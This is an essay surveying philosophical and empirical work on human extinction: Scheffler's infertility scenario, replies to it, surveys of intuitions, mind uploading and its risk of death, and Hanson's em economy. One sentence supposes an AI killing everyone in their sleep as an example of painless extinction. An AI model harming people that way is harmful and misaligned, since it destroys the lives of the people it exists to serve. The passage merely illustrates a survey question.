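The best-known discussion of this case is in *The Afterlife* by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012). By "the afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He took the infertility case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, which is set in 2021, more than 25 years after the last recorded birth. He begins with a cruder example, in which an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after you die of old age. Most people would find that horrifying, partly because the asteroid would kill their children and friends. Scheffler thinks people would still be horrified by universal infertility, even though it kills nobody.

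Scheffler expects many activities to lose their point. Cancer research is valuable because of the many people a cure would save, but a cure may be decades away. Novelists and historians write partly for readers they will never meet. People who keep up a language, a religion or a nation want it to outlast them. Scheffler suspects that people would even get less from reading, food and sex, because they may think of a good life as part of a continuing series of generations. In James's novel, most people sink into apathy and some lavish attention on dolls, while the government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns.

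Scheffler doesn't insist on these details. His afterlife conjecture is only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. But they would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship might matter more than before.

The conjecture is a prediction about psychology, but Scheffler thinks it also reveals what people believe about value. Suppose your work seemed pointless because humanity was about to end, and someone offered you a drug that made you falsely believe it would continue. You probably wouldn't think the drug had made your work worthwhile again. That would mean you think the work's value depends on humanity actually having a future. Scheffler admits that people could be mistaken about this. He thinks cancer research really would lose its value, but he is less certain about a study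 of Bulgarian military history.

Cancer research illustrates the asteroid scenario better than the infertility scenario. If births stopped today and researchers found a cure in twenty years, more than six billion people would still be alive to benefit. They would also be older on average than people are now, so more likely to need it. The conjecture is more convincing for things that are meant to last, such as a language.

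On selfishness, Scheffler also argues that in one respect the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival. Almost everyone alive today will be dead within about a century, and nobody treats that as a crisis. For people now living, the infertile world differs only in that no new people arrive, yet they would regard it as a catastrophe. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, objects that the catastrophe is the combination of the present generation dying and nobody replacing it. The case therefore can't show which loss is worse. For that, we would also need to consider a world in which nobody is born and nobody dies.

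### Replies from Wolf, Frankfurt and Kolodny

Scheffler's lectures were published in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from other philosophers. Susan Wolf's reply is the most interesting, according to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Wolf accepts that news of humanity's approaching end would badly shake people, but thinks they should in time "snap out of it", because they could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. Both philosophers discuss Alvy Singer, a boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death, while Wolf thinks he should do his homework either way.

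Scheffler needs to explain why human extinction in a hundred years would undermine our activities when extinction in a billion years doesn't. He suggests that people can't grasp such long spans, and he isn't sure that they have a reason for treating the two cases differently. Wolf therefore has the better argument about how people should react, though Scheffler may still be right about how they would react.

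Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, supports Wolf's side with the example of an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The artist knows that it will melt by dawn and that nobody may photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still enjoy the same sculpture, so carving it seems no less worthwhile. Timmerman thinks most people's projects are mainly meant to benefit people already alive, and that those who lose a project could take up another. If so, infertility need not make most lives worse overall. Trisel (2004) likewise argues that it is a great exaggeration to call life without future generations empty and pointless.

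Timmerman adds that people might still be right to lament the end of humanity, because the world would contain less good than they had reason to expect. So the last people could have something to regret even if their own lives went well. But he is too optimistic about would-be parents, because someone who has always wanted children can't easily make up for not having them by taking up another pursuit, such as sculpture.

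Harry Frankfurt points out that music and friendship don't depend on future generations, and that people can enjoy research for its own sake. He adds that much of what we care about would also lose its importance if we had no contemporaries, which suggests that people need others to be aware of them, whether those others live now or later. Frankfurt doubts that the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, since it may be little more than a desire that natural selection has given us.

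According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), Niko Kolodny replies that he thinks people would see themselves as having stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival than their own, but that this concern may ultimately be egoistic. Scheffler offers a similar choice between dying sooner while humanity continues and living longer as the only human on Earth, and he wouldn't hesitate to die sooner. But most people would dread being alone, so this choice reveals little about their concern for future generations. A fairer test would offer extra years among other people, in a world where no more children would be born.

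### When machines care for the last people

Benatar worries that the last generation would have nobody to feed or nurse it, which is also a selfish reason to fear infertility. Scheffler adds that older generations might suffer too, if the young saw no reason to support them. But he points out that "caregiver robots" could remove this problem, and he finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. He first thought such robots were pure science fiction, but later found news reports of companies developing them.

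Machines could keep the last generation fed and medically treated, but loneliness would be harder to prevent. By the time the youngest person was 110, perhaps a few thousand people would be left, scattered over several continents. If Frankfurt is right that people need others to be aware of them, the last few would lose the most, because they would have no successors and few contemporaries. AI companions might comfort them but could not satisfy a desire to be known by another human.

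Capable machines could also take away some of the meaning that infertility had left. Wolf expects people to find purpose in helping each other, and an ageing world would ordinarily need a lot of help. If machines did all the nursing and supplied the electricity, a person of 60 would have fewer ways to be useful to a person of 90. People might still prefer human visitors to machines, so they could still do something for each other, but nobody's survival would depend on it.

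An end to ageing would change the infertility scenario more than good nursing would. There would be no births and hardly any deaths, which is close to the world needed to answer Hiller's objection. Research would still help people, plays would still have audiences, and languages would still have speakers. Most of what Scheffler expects infertility to spoil would last as long as these people did. This suggests that people need someone to carry on what they value, and that it may matter less whether that is someone new.

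Scheffler has a different worry about such a world, because he argues that we value love, achievement and much else because of their place in a life that ends. Niko Kolodny replies that an endless life could have endless stages and would still involve danger, and that things other than time could be scarce. Scheffler may be right that people who never aged would have different values, but that wouldn't show that their lives had none.

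Equivalence theorists can object to the despair Scheffler describes even if everyone is well fed, because living people suffer it. But this despair depends on people knowing that the end is near and minding it. In a slow decline through low birth rates, most generations would still have a long human future ahead of them. People who had chosen extinction might not despair at all.

### Reasons that do not depend on how the last people feel

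Even if the last generation is comfortable and cheerful, it may still be bad that it is the last. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity continues, many of them horribly, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. On the total view, that difference matters because future lives would add well-being. Other philosophers have looked for an explanation that doesn't depend on adding up lives.

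James Lenman argued in 2002 that, from an impersonal point of view, it makes no difference whether humanity ends sooner or later. Some generation has to be the last, and postponing the end passes its hardships to other people. He still thinks we have "generation-centred" reasons to prefer a later end, much as parents have reasons to care more about their own children than about strangers. One objection is that it matters whether a person dies at 30 or 80, even though everyone dies eventually. Lenman could reply that universal infertility, unlike an early death, doesn't shorten anyone's life. But timing could still matter impersonally. If good nursing machines are fifty years away, for example, a last generation that grows old after they arrive would suffer less.

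Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, so she concludes that extinction is wrong only because of its effects on people who do exist, such as pain, early death or psychological harm. This seems to leave out losses that give nobody a complaint, such as the end of a musical tradition when the last violinist dies without a pupil. A contractualist can reply that the theory covers only what people owe to each other, so the end of music could be a great loss without being a wrong.

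Johann Frick denies that the happiness a possible person would have is a reason to create that person. But he thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of capacities such as language, reasoning and art, and that we therefore have reason to preserve it. On his view, infertility would be bad even if the last people were perfectly content. One objection is that a few million people could preserve these capacities as well as ten billion could, so his argument gives no reason to want a large population. Frick could accept this, since he is only explaining why humanity should survive. If he is right, a few communities that kept having children, such as the Amish, could prevent most of the loss.

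In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that we have a duty not to destroy the possibility of future human life. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, so morality might disappear with them. A critic could object that a world without people contains no unfulfilled duties, just as a world without fires is no worse for lacking firefighters. Jonas could reply that the duty falls on people alive now, who would fail in it by letting the last moral agents disappear. That answers the logical objection, but he still has to show that a world with moral agents is worth preserving. If nobody caused the infertility, the last generation would break this duty only by failing to look for a cure.

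Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued in 2020 that causing human extinction would wrong people in the past. Earlier generations gave up their lives and livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear when the benefits of a sacrifice count as realised. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom arguably achieved his aim long ago. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that other sacrifices had no end date, such as those of people who endured persecution to pass on a faith. That gives the dead some claim against a humanity that chooses extinction, but not a strong claim on any one couple, because few people would think a couple owes their ancestors a child they don't want.

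### The choice between 80% and 100%

These arguments rely heavily on intuitions, some of which psychologists have tested. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those people were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80%, or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

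The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Each person saw either the original question or one of four variants. In the first variant, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the second, it made people unable to have children but killed nobody. In the third, participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and in the fourth they were told that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The students saw only the original or the fourth variant.

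| What the catastrophe does | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilises people | 47% | 29% | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Kills people, but survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

(Share finding extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.)

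Sterilisation doubled the share in Britain. The increase in the United States was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In the two samples combined, the share rose from 22% to 39%, so sterilisation probably has an effect, but its size is uncertain.

A simple calculation shows how sterilisation could change the answer. Let H be the badness of the direct harm if it happened to everyone, and L the badness of losing humanity's future. If the direct harm is proportional to the number of victims, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% is 0.8H, and the difference between 80% and 100% is 0.2H + L. The second is greater if

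L > 0.6H.

H is enormous when the catastrophe kills people and much smaller when it sterilises them, so someone who thinks the loss of the future is equally bad in both cases can give different answers. This suggests that many people care about the lost future, but that the deaths outweigh it in their comparison. The increase doesn't show that they consider sterilising everyone worse than killing everyone.

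Even in the sterilisation version, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the American ones did not find extinction uniquely bad. These participants need not be equivalence theorists, who hold that L is zero. They could think extinction very bad but consider the step from no catastrophe to 80% infertility worse than the further step to extinction, because making 80% of the world infertile would harm billions of people who wanted children.

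Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The effect of their reminder supports this, although the reminder may also have hinted at the answer they expected. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but that doesn't show that reflection caused the difference. Another 71 people, whose main cause was reducing existential risk, answered very differently. Among those with the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the original version and 95% in the version with a wonderful future.

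### Newer surveys and painless extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked more directly whether extinction would be bad. The samples were 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, 66% to 70% said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In the earlier study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad, but they could answer only "bad" or "not bad".

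Most participants in the newer surveys imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, so their answers to the general question don't separate the deaths from the loss of the future. When Coleman and colleagues asked separately about painful and painless extinction, people thought the painful kind was worse but on average considered both bad. This counts against the idea that people object only to suffering. But a painless extinction could still involve early deaths, for example if an AI killed everyone in their sleep. Participants could object to those deaths without caring about future generations.

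The reasons people gave suggest that many care about more than the deaths. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two are close to the concerns of Scheffler, Frick and Jonas. But none of these questions described people who freely chose to have no children and then lived contented lives. The sterilisation version comes closest, but its victims had no choice. A better test would compare chosen with forced childlessness while keeping the last generation's comfort and lifespan the same.

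### How much intuitions should count

Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would react, so evidence about their attitudes bears on it. For this reason, Hiller recommends that philosophers who study how we value future generations turn to social science. The surveys so far measure moral judgements, though, and someone can call extinction terrible without losing interest in music or work. Researchers could ask people which projects they would drop in an infertile world, but people may not be good at predicting this. Many might adapt as Wolf hopes.

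The survey answers are weaker evidence about whether extinction really is bad. Adding a few sentences that promised a utopian future raised the share of Americans who found extinction uniquely bad from 19% to 67%. Some of that change is reasonable, because a better future is a greater loss. But the change also means that the 19% figure doesn't show a settled public rejection of further-loss views, and the 67% figure doesn't show public support for them because it depends on a promise of utopia that nobody can make.

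If Frankfurt is right that natural selection gave us the wish for humanity to continue, we would probably have that wish whether or not humanity's survival was valuable, so the wish is poor evidence of that value. It would be no less real, as Scheffler argues about the desire for descendants, and no less painful to disappoint. We can therefore use intuitions to learn a good deal about what the last generation would lose, even if we can't use them to settle whether an empty Earth would be worse than an inhabited one.

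## Uploading everyone: survival, copying or death

If everyone uploaded, it might be impossible to tell whether anyone had died, unlike in an infertile world. Suppose every person alive chooses to upload, nobody has biological children afterwards, and the last human bodies are gone by 2200. The emulations remember their childhoods, quarrel with their relatives and say they are glad they uploaded. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so this is terminal extinction. It may also be the death of 8.2 billion people, depending on whether emulations are conscious and whether a conscious emulation is the same person as the one whose brain it copies.

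### Three procedures

In destructive scanning, technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron and its connections through the images, and a computer then runs a model of the traced network. The person is dead, in the ordinary medical sense, before the slicing begins. In 2018 the company Nectome proposed preserving the brains of terminally ill customers for possible uploading later, and called its procedure "100 percent fatal". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up.

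A non-destructive scanner would record the same detail in a living brain. The patient would go home afterwards, while the emulation started up elsewhere.

In gradual replacement, surgeons or tiny machines would swap neurons one at a time for artificial parts that do the same job. The patient could stay awake throughout. By the end, the whole brain would be artificial, and its functions could be moved to a computer.

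Only destructive scanning resembles anything scientists can do now. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes mapping at the level of synapses as inherently destructive. Scanning a living person's brain activity at a resolution of one cubic millimetre blends the signals of tens of thousands of neurons into each measurement. Nobody has yet replaced a single neuron in a living person with an artificial part that does everything the neuron did.

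### How far the technology has come

Zanichelli and colleagues call a brain model a simulation if it only matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall it or report that it had no such memory.

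Fruit flies are the most advanced case. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of the 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. It contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work, even though AI did part of the tracing, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

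In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model uses simple units for neurons and has no rules for changing the connections between them, so the fly can't form memories. A person uploaded this way would never remember anything that happened after the scan.

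The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes five years. Other researchers have trained a neural network on recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it could predict how individual neurons would respond to new images. The network learned from the neurons' activity, not their wiring, so it is a simulation.

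A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over a thousand times as many as a mouse's. At current speeds, scanning a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is less than a millionth of the whole. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the mapping software's errors in each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking an entire brain by hand would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

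AI is reducing that work. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Universal uploading would need a far cheaper method, because mapping one human brain at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. Scanning 8.2 billion people within a century at current speeds would also take about 25 trillion microscopes, or 3,000 for each person.

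Computing power is less of an obstacle. One team has run a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at roughly a hundredth of the speed of a real brain. But the team estimated the connections from coarse brain scans, so the model didn't contain any particular person's synapses.

Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out much of how each neuron behaves. Researchers can measure this behaviour in small animals by recording their neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever be able to record every neuron in a human brain. Researchers would then have to infer the behaviour from structure, and it is still unclear which details matter. Hormones or non-neuronal cells might be essential. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims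 to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether this is feasible or useful.

In a survey of 312 neuroscientists published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found a median forecast of about 2125 for the first human emulation. The median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that a preserved brain contains enough information to make one. AI systems that do much of the research could make the date much earlier, but they can't recover information that preservation has destroyed.

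### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

A good enough emulation would say the same things whether or not it felt anything, so nobody could tell if it did by asking it. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers used a thought experiment to argue that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious.

In a thought experiment, Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has a silicon brain in which every part responds to the others exactly as the matching neuron does in Dave's, so Robot behaves exactly like Dave. Between them is a long row of intermediate cases, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip. If Robot experiences nothing, consciousness has to disappear somewhere along the row.

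Consciousness might disappear all at once, so that replacing a single neuron ends a person's vivid experience of a basketball game. Chalmers rejects this because it would require a break in the laws of nature at an arbitrary point, unlike any other break we know.

Or consciousness might fade along the row. Joe, halfway along, would see pale pink where Dave sees bright red, and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe's brain does everything that Dave's does, so Joe would say the colours are dazzling and seem to believe it. He would be a rational, attentive person who is completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible too, and concludes that Robot must be as conscious as Dave.

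Some people are this wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers can reply that they have a disorder, whereas Joe's brain works perfectly. The philosopher Ned Block objects that a person whose introspection fails so badly does seem to have a disorder, and that Chalmers can't rule out a disorder in Joe just because his brain functions like Dave's.

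Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the argument's conclusion would still hold if only living neurons could do exactly what neurons do. The argument gives no reason to think an emulation would be conscious if it left something out, as the first emulations probably would.

### Biological views

On a biological view, consciousness is a kind of activity in living tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Chalmers's argument seems to force people with this view to accept that experience would either vanish suddenly or fade gradually as a brain's neurons were replaced one by one with chips. Mogensen offers them a way to avoid both conclusions.

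If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced it with gold one speck at a time, there might be no fact, halfway through, about whether it was still a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never be a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, after enough replacements it is unclear whether the activity in Joe's head still counts as brain activity, and so whether he is having Dave's vivid experience. But he never has a dimmer one, so he is never a clearly conscious person who is mistaken about what he sees.

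This reply requires that consciousness can have borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find that hard to accept, because it seems that a creature either feels something or doesn't. Mogensen answers that humans evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life hard to believe.

It also requires what Mogensen calls neural holism, the assumption that an experience belongs to a pattern of activity across the whole brain and that no part of the pattern is conscious by itself. If the remaining brain tissue could be conscious on its own, surgeons could replace all the neurons for vision first, and Joe would hear the game but see nothing, without noticing. Neural holism is controversial even among people who think consciousness is biological.

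Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't detect. They would have to accept that a single neuron can make the difference between having experience and having none, and Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Joe's experience might likewise represent a vivid game until the last moment.

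Mogensen shows that someone who already finds the biological view plausible doesn't have to abandon it because of Chalmers's argument, but he doesn't show that silicon can't be conscious. Because that popular argument is flawed, it is reasonable to think emulations would probably be conscious, but not to be nearly certain of it.

### Integrated information theory

A different objection comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ is roughly how much the present state of a whole system constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. It depends on the physical system, not the software it runs. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, so Φ is tiny even if the program is a perfect model of a brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch compares a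 simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet.

On this theory, chips wired together like neurons could be as conscious as a brain. Gradual replacement might therefore preserve a person's consciousness until they moved from those chips to an ordinary data centre. The choice of hardware would determine whether the person lived or died, though no user would notice the difference.

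Chalmers's argument can be extended to this case by replacing two neighbouring chips with one that does the work of both, and repeating until a single processor does everything. Behaviour never changes, so if the final processor is not conscious, consciousness must again have faded unnoticed or vanished suddenly. Tononi could accept one of these, since his theory allows consciousness to change while behaviour stays the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more damaging objection when he showed that the theory assigns an enormous Φ to simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which most people would take as a reason to doubt the theory.

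The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a test in which surgeons would replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip and ask the patient whether anything was missing. If patients kept losing part of their experience and no chip design could restore it, that would be evidence that silicon can't support consciousness. But a chip that perfectly copied the function of the part it replaced would make the patient report that all was well even if it wasn't, as Joe does. So the test could give people a good reason not to upload, but it couldn't show that uploading was safe.

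### When the original survives beside the copy

Suppose that emulations are conscious. Ruth lies down in a non-destructive scanner and gets up an hour later. In the next room, an emulation remembers lying down and is surprised to find itself in a computer. It is hard to believe that Ruth has moved into the computer, because she is still in the scanning room. If a nurse then offered to kill her painlessly because she had already been uploaded, she would have good reason to refuse.

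Destructive scanning produces the same emulation by the same method as non-destructive scanning, and differs only in destroying Ruth's brain. If the emulation isn't Ruth when her brain survives the scan, it is odd to think that destroying her brain could make it her.

Torres makes the related argument that a computer can run two copies of an uploaded mind, but there can't be two of the same self. If both were you, you could be in France and China at once, and if one died you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that uploading a mind wouldn't upload the person, and cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide.

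Psychological-continuity theorists hold that a future person is you if they have your memories, character and intentions, and have them because you did. Most add that there must be only one such person. A single emulation of Ruth would then be Ruth if her brain was gone, and two emulations would be two new people. This avoids Torres's contradiction, but it makes Ruth's survival depend on whether a technician in another building had started a second copy, which seems to have nothing to do with her.

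Bodily-continuity theorists think that you go where your body goes, or at least where your living brain goes. Bernard Williams supported this view in 1970 with an example. Suppose you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that your memories will first be replaced with another person's. Most people would still be afraid, as if they expected to feel the pain. But if surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say that you had gone with it, apparently because your mind had. This second case favours the mind over the body, unless the brain is the part of the body that counts.

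| What happens to Ruth | Psychological continuity | Bodily continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan, one emulation | She survives | She dies |
| Destructive scan, two emulations | She dies, on most versions | She dies |
| Non-destructive scan | She survives in her own body | She survives in her own body |
| Gradual replacement | She survives | Disputed |

People disagree about whether someone would survive the gradual replacement of their brain with silicon. Bodies survive the replacement of their parts all the time, but the new parts are not usually silicon. Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload. If surgeons replaced 1% of your brain each month and you felt the same throughout, there would be no obvious month in which you died. But the surgeons could work faster and finish in a day, or even a second. The one-second version looks much like a destructive scan,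 and there is no obvious speed at which survival turns into death. So either gradual replacement is more dangerous than it seems, or destructive scanning is less dangerous than it seems.

### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this dispute is about the wrong thing, because identity doesn't matter in itself. He thought we have reason to care about our psychological relation to a future person, such as whether that person has our memories and character. In his example, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, you would presumably have survived, since people can live with half a brain. But you can't be both people, and there is no reason to pick one, so strictly speaking you no longer exist. Yet your psychological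 relation to each of them is as good as it would have been if the other transplant had failed.

Parfit applied this to a case much like Ruth's. A scanner makes a replica on Mars but damages the original man's heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit thought this was about as good for the man as ordinary survival, because the replica would go on with his life. By the same reasoning, Ruth would lose little in a destructive scan, whether or not the emulation counted as her.

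Few people in the man's position would feel calm. Parfit would say that they fear losing a deep further fact about who they are, and that no such fact exists. He may be right, but a theory that implies a dying man loses almost nothing needs strong support, and the split-brain case is very unlike anything people have experienced. Williams's torture example also suggests that we care about something besides memory and character.

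Schneider doubts that destructive uploading preserves the person. Ordinary objects, including people, follow a continuous path through space, but when Ruth is uploaded, her brain stays in the laboratory while data travel to a computer that may be thousands of miles away. Schneider also doesn't think a mind is a program, because a program is an abstract pattern, like an equation, and a person is a particular thing. A program running on a particular machine is a particular thing too, as a defender of uploading could reply, but that doesn't make it Ruth, any more than two performances of a song are the same performance.

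### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading would be irrational even for someone who thought it would probably work. He modelled his argument on Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God even if God's existence is doubtful. If uploading works, you gain a longer and perhaps better life, but if it fails, you die. Agar expects that by the time anyone can upload, medicine will offer long, healthy lives to people who keep their bodies, so the gain will be modest. He concludes that you should refuse as long as there is some chance that uploading would kill you.

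Neil Levy replied that this rule forbids too much. Almost everything carries some risk of death, including driving to see a friend, so a chance above zero can't be enough to make an act irrational. The size of the risk has to count. Let p be the chance of surviving the upload, B the number of good years you would have if you stayed biological, and U the number you would have as an emulation. If you care only about your expected number of good years, you should upload when

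p × U > B.

With a 40% chance of survival, U must be more than 2.5 times B. Someone with 40 years left would need more than 100 good years as an emulation. If emulations lasted for thousands of years and medicine could add only a few decades, that person should upload. Many people would still reasonably refuse, because they might value the thousandth year less than the next one.

The wager is also much weaker for the dying, because a person with a week to live risks losing only that week. Agar's argument therefore hardly counts against a policy of keeping your body for as long as it works and uploading at the end.

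### The expected number of deaths

The same sum can be done for everyone at once. Let c be your confidence that emulations are conscious, and s your confidence that a conscious emulation is the same person. If all 8.2 billion people upload destructively,

expected deaths = 8.2 billion × (1 − c × s).

Someone who is 80% confident of the first and 50% confident of the second gives each person a 40% chance of surviving. The expected death toll is then 60% of 8.2 billion people, or about 4.9 billion.

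| Expected deaths (billions) | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 50% | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| c = 80% | 6.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| c = 95% | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

For someone who is 80% confident that emulations are conscious and 50% confident that they preserve identity, ten more points of confidence about identity would lower expected deaths by about 660 million, while ten more points about consciousness would lower them by 410 million. Certainty that emulations are conscious would still leave 4.1 billion expected deaths if confidence about identity stayed at 50%. Even someone who was 99% sure of both would still expect about 160 million deaths, roughly twice the number killed in the Second World War.

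The expected toll of 4.9 billion is an average, and the actual toll would probably be either zero or 8.2 billion. If one carefully made emulation is conscious, the others very likely are too, and the same goes for identity. So on these numbers there is a 40% chance that everyone survives, a 40% chance that everyone dies and 8.2 billion new people take over their memories, and a 20% chance that everyone dies and the computers contain no experience. Doctors can stop a normal medical procedure after the first few deaths, but the early uploads wouldn't provide such a warning.

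If there is a 25% chance that Parfit is right that identity doesn't matter, a quarter of the 3.3 billion expected deaths that leave a conscious copy are no real loss, and the total falls to about 4.1 billion. His view doesn't reduce the 1.6 billion expected deaths in which the emulation feels nothing.

The years of life lost also depend on when people upload. If people upload with 40 years left to live, 4.9 billion deaths mean the loss of nearly 200 billion years of life. If everyone waits until their last week, the loss is under 100 million years, about two thousand times less. Either way, the species would end if nobody had biological children. With non-destructive scanning, nobody has to die early unless people decide that the originals are no longer needed.

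### Why nobody might notice

If universal uploading killed everyone, there would be no bodies in the street or grieving families, and the people who had died could not object. A conscious copy would sincerely believe that it was the person who went into the scanner, and an emulation that felt nothing would say the same. Either would tell its relatives that the procedure was painless and that they should upload too.

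The clinics would have killed nobody on purpose, so this would count as non-violent extinction even if 8.2 billion people had died. An equivalence theorist could still condemn it for cutting billions of lives short. Consent would not remove the objection, because people who believe they will wake up in a computer haven't agreed to die. Their consent would be better if the clinic told them it didn't know whether anyone had ever survived uploading.

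### Who would upload

Surveys have mostly asked whether people think uploading is survivable or acceptable, not whether they would do it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, just over half of those who answered the question regarded replacing a brain with a digital emulation as death, and just over a quarter as survival. If we leave out the undecided and treat the split as a probability, the chance of surviving is about a third, which means nearly 5.5 billion expected deaths if everyone uploaded. Philosophers could easily be wrong about this, but their view is probably still a reason to hesitate before uploading.

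Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that ordinary people who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve of uploading, while those who cared more about purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn it. People who approve of someone else's upload may still not want to be uploaded themselves, but familiarity could change attitudes quickly if the first emulations seemed happy.

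Even rich technology enthusiasts disagree about uploading. Altman expects it to become possible in his lifetime. The investor Peter Thiel, who wants people to become immortal, told an interviewer, "I'd rather have my body." If only 1% of people felt as Thiel does, 82 million humans would remain. Free choice is therefore no more likely to end the species through uploading than through childlessness, unless staying biological becomes too costly, for instance because people have to compete with emulations for work.

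## Competition that pushes people to become digital workers

People can only refuse to upload if they can afford to stay biological. Suppose nobody forces anyone to upload, but emulations do nearly every job for less than a biological human needs for food and rent. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes such a world in detail. Most of Hanson's predictions don't depend on whether emulations are conscious, because employers would pay for the work either way.

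### How copying drives down wages

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, whereas a copy of a trained emulation can start work at once. Hanson explained to Gizmodo what each copy would have to earn:

wage = running cost + (training cost / number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to attract a second competitor.

Suppose running an emulation costs $2,000 a year. Training one as a contract lawyer costs $500,000, or $50,000 a year over a ten-year career. Leaving out the extra, the lowest wage that covers these costs is:

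| Copies sharing the training cost | Lowest yearly wage |
|---|---|
| 1 | $52,000 |
| 100 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | $2,005 |

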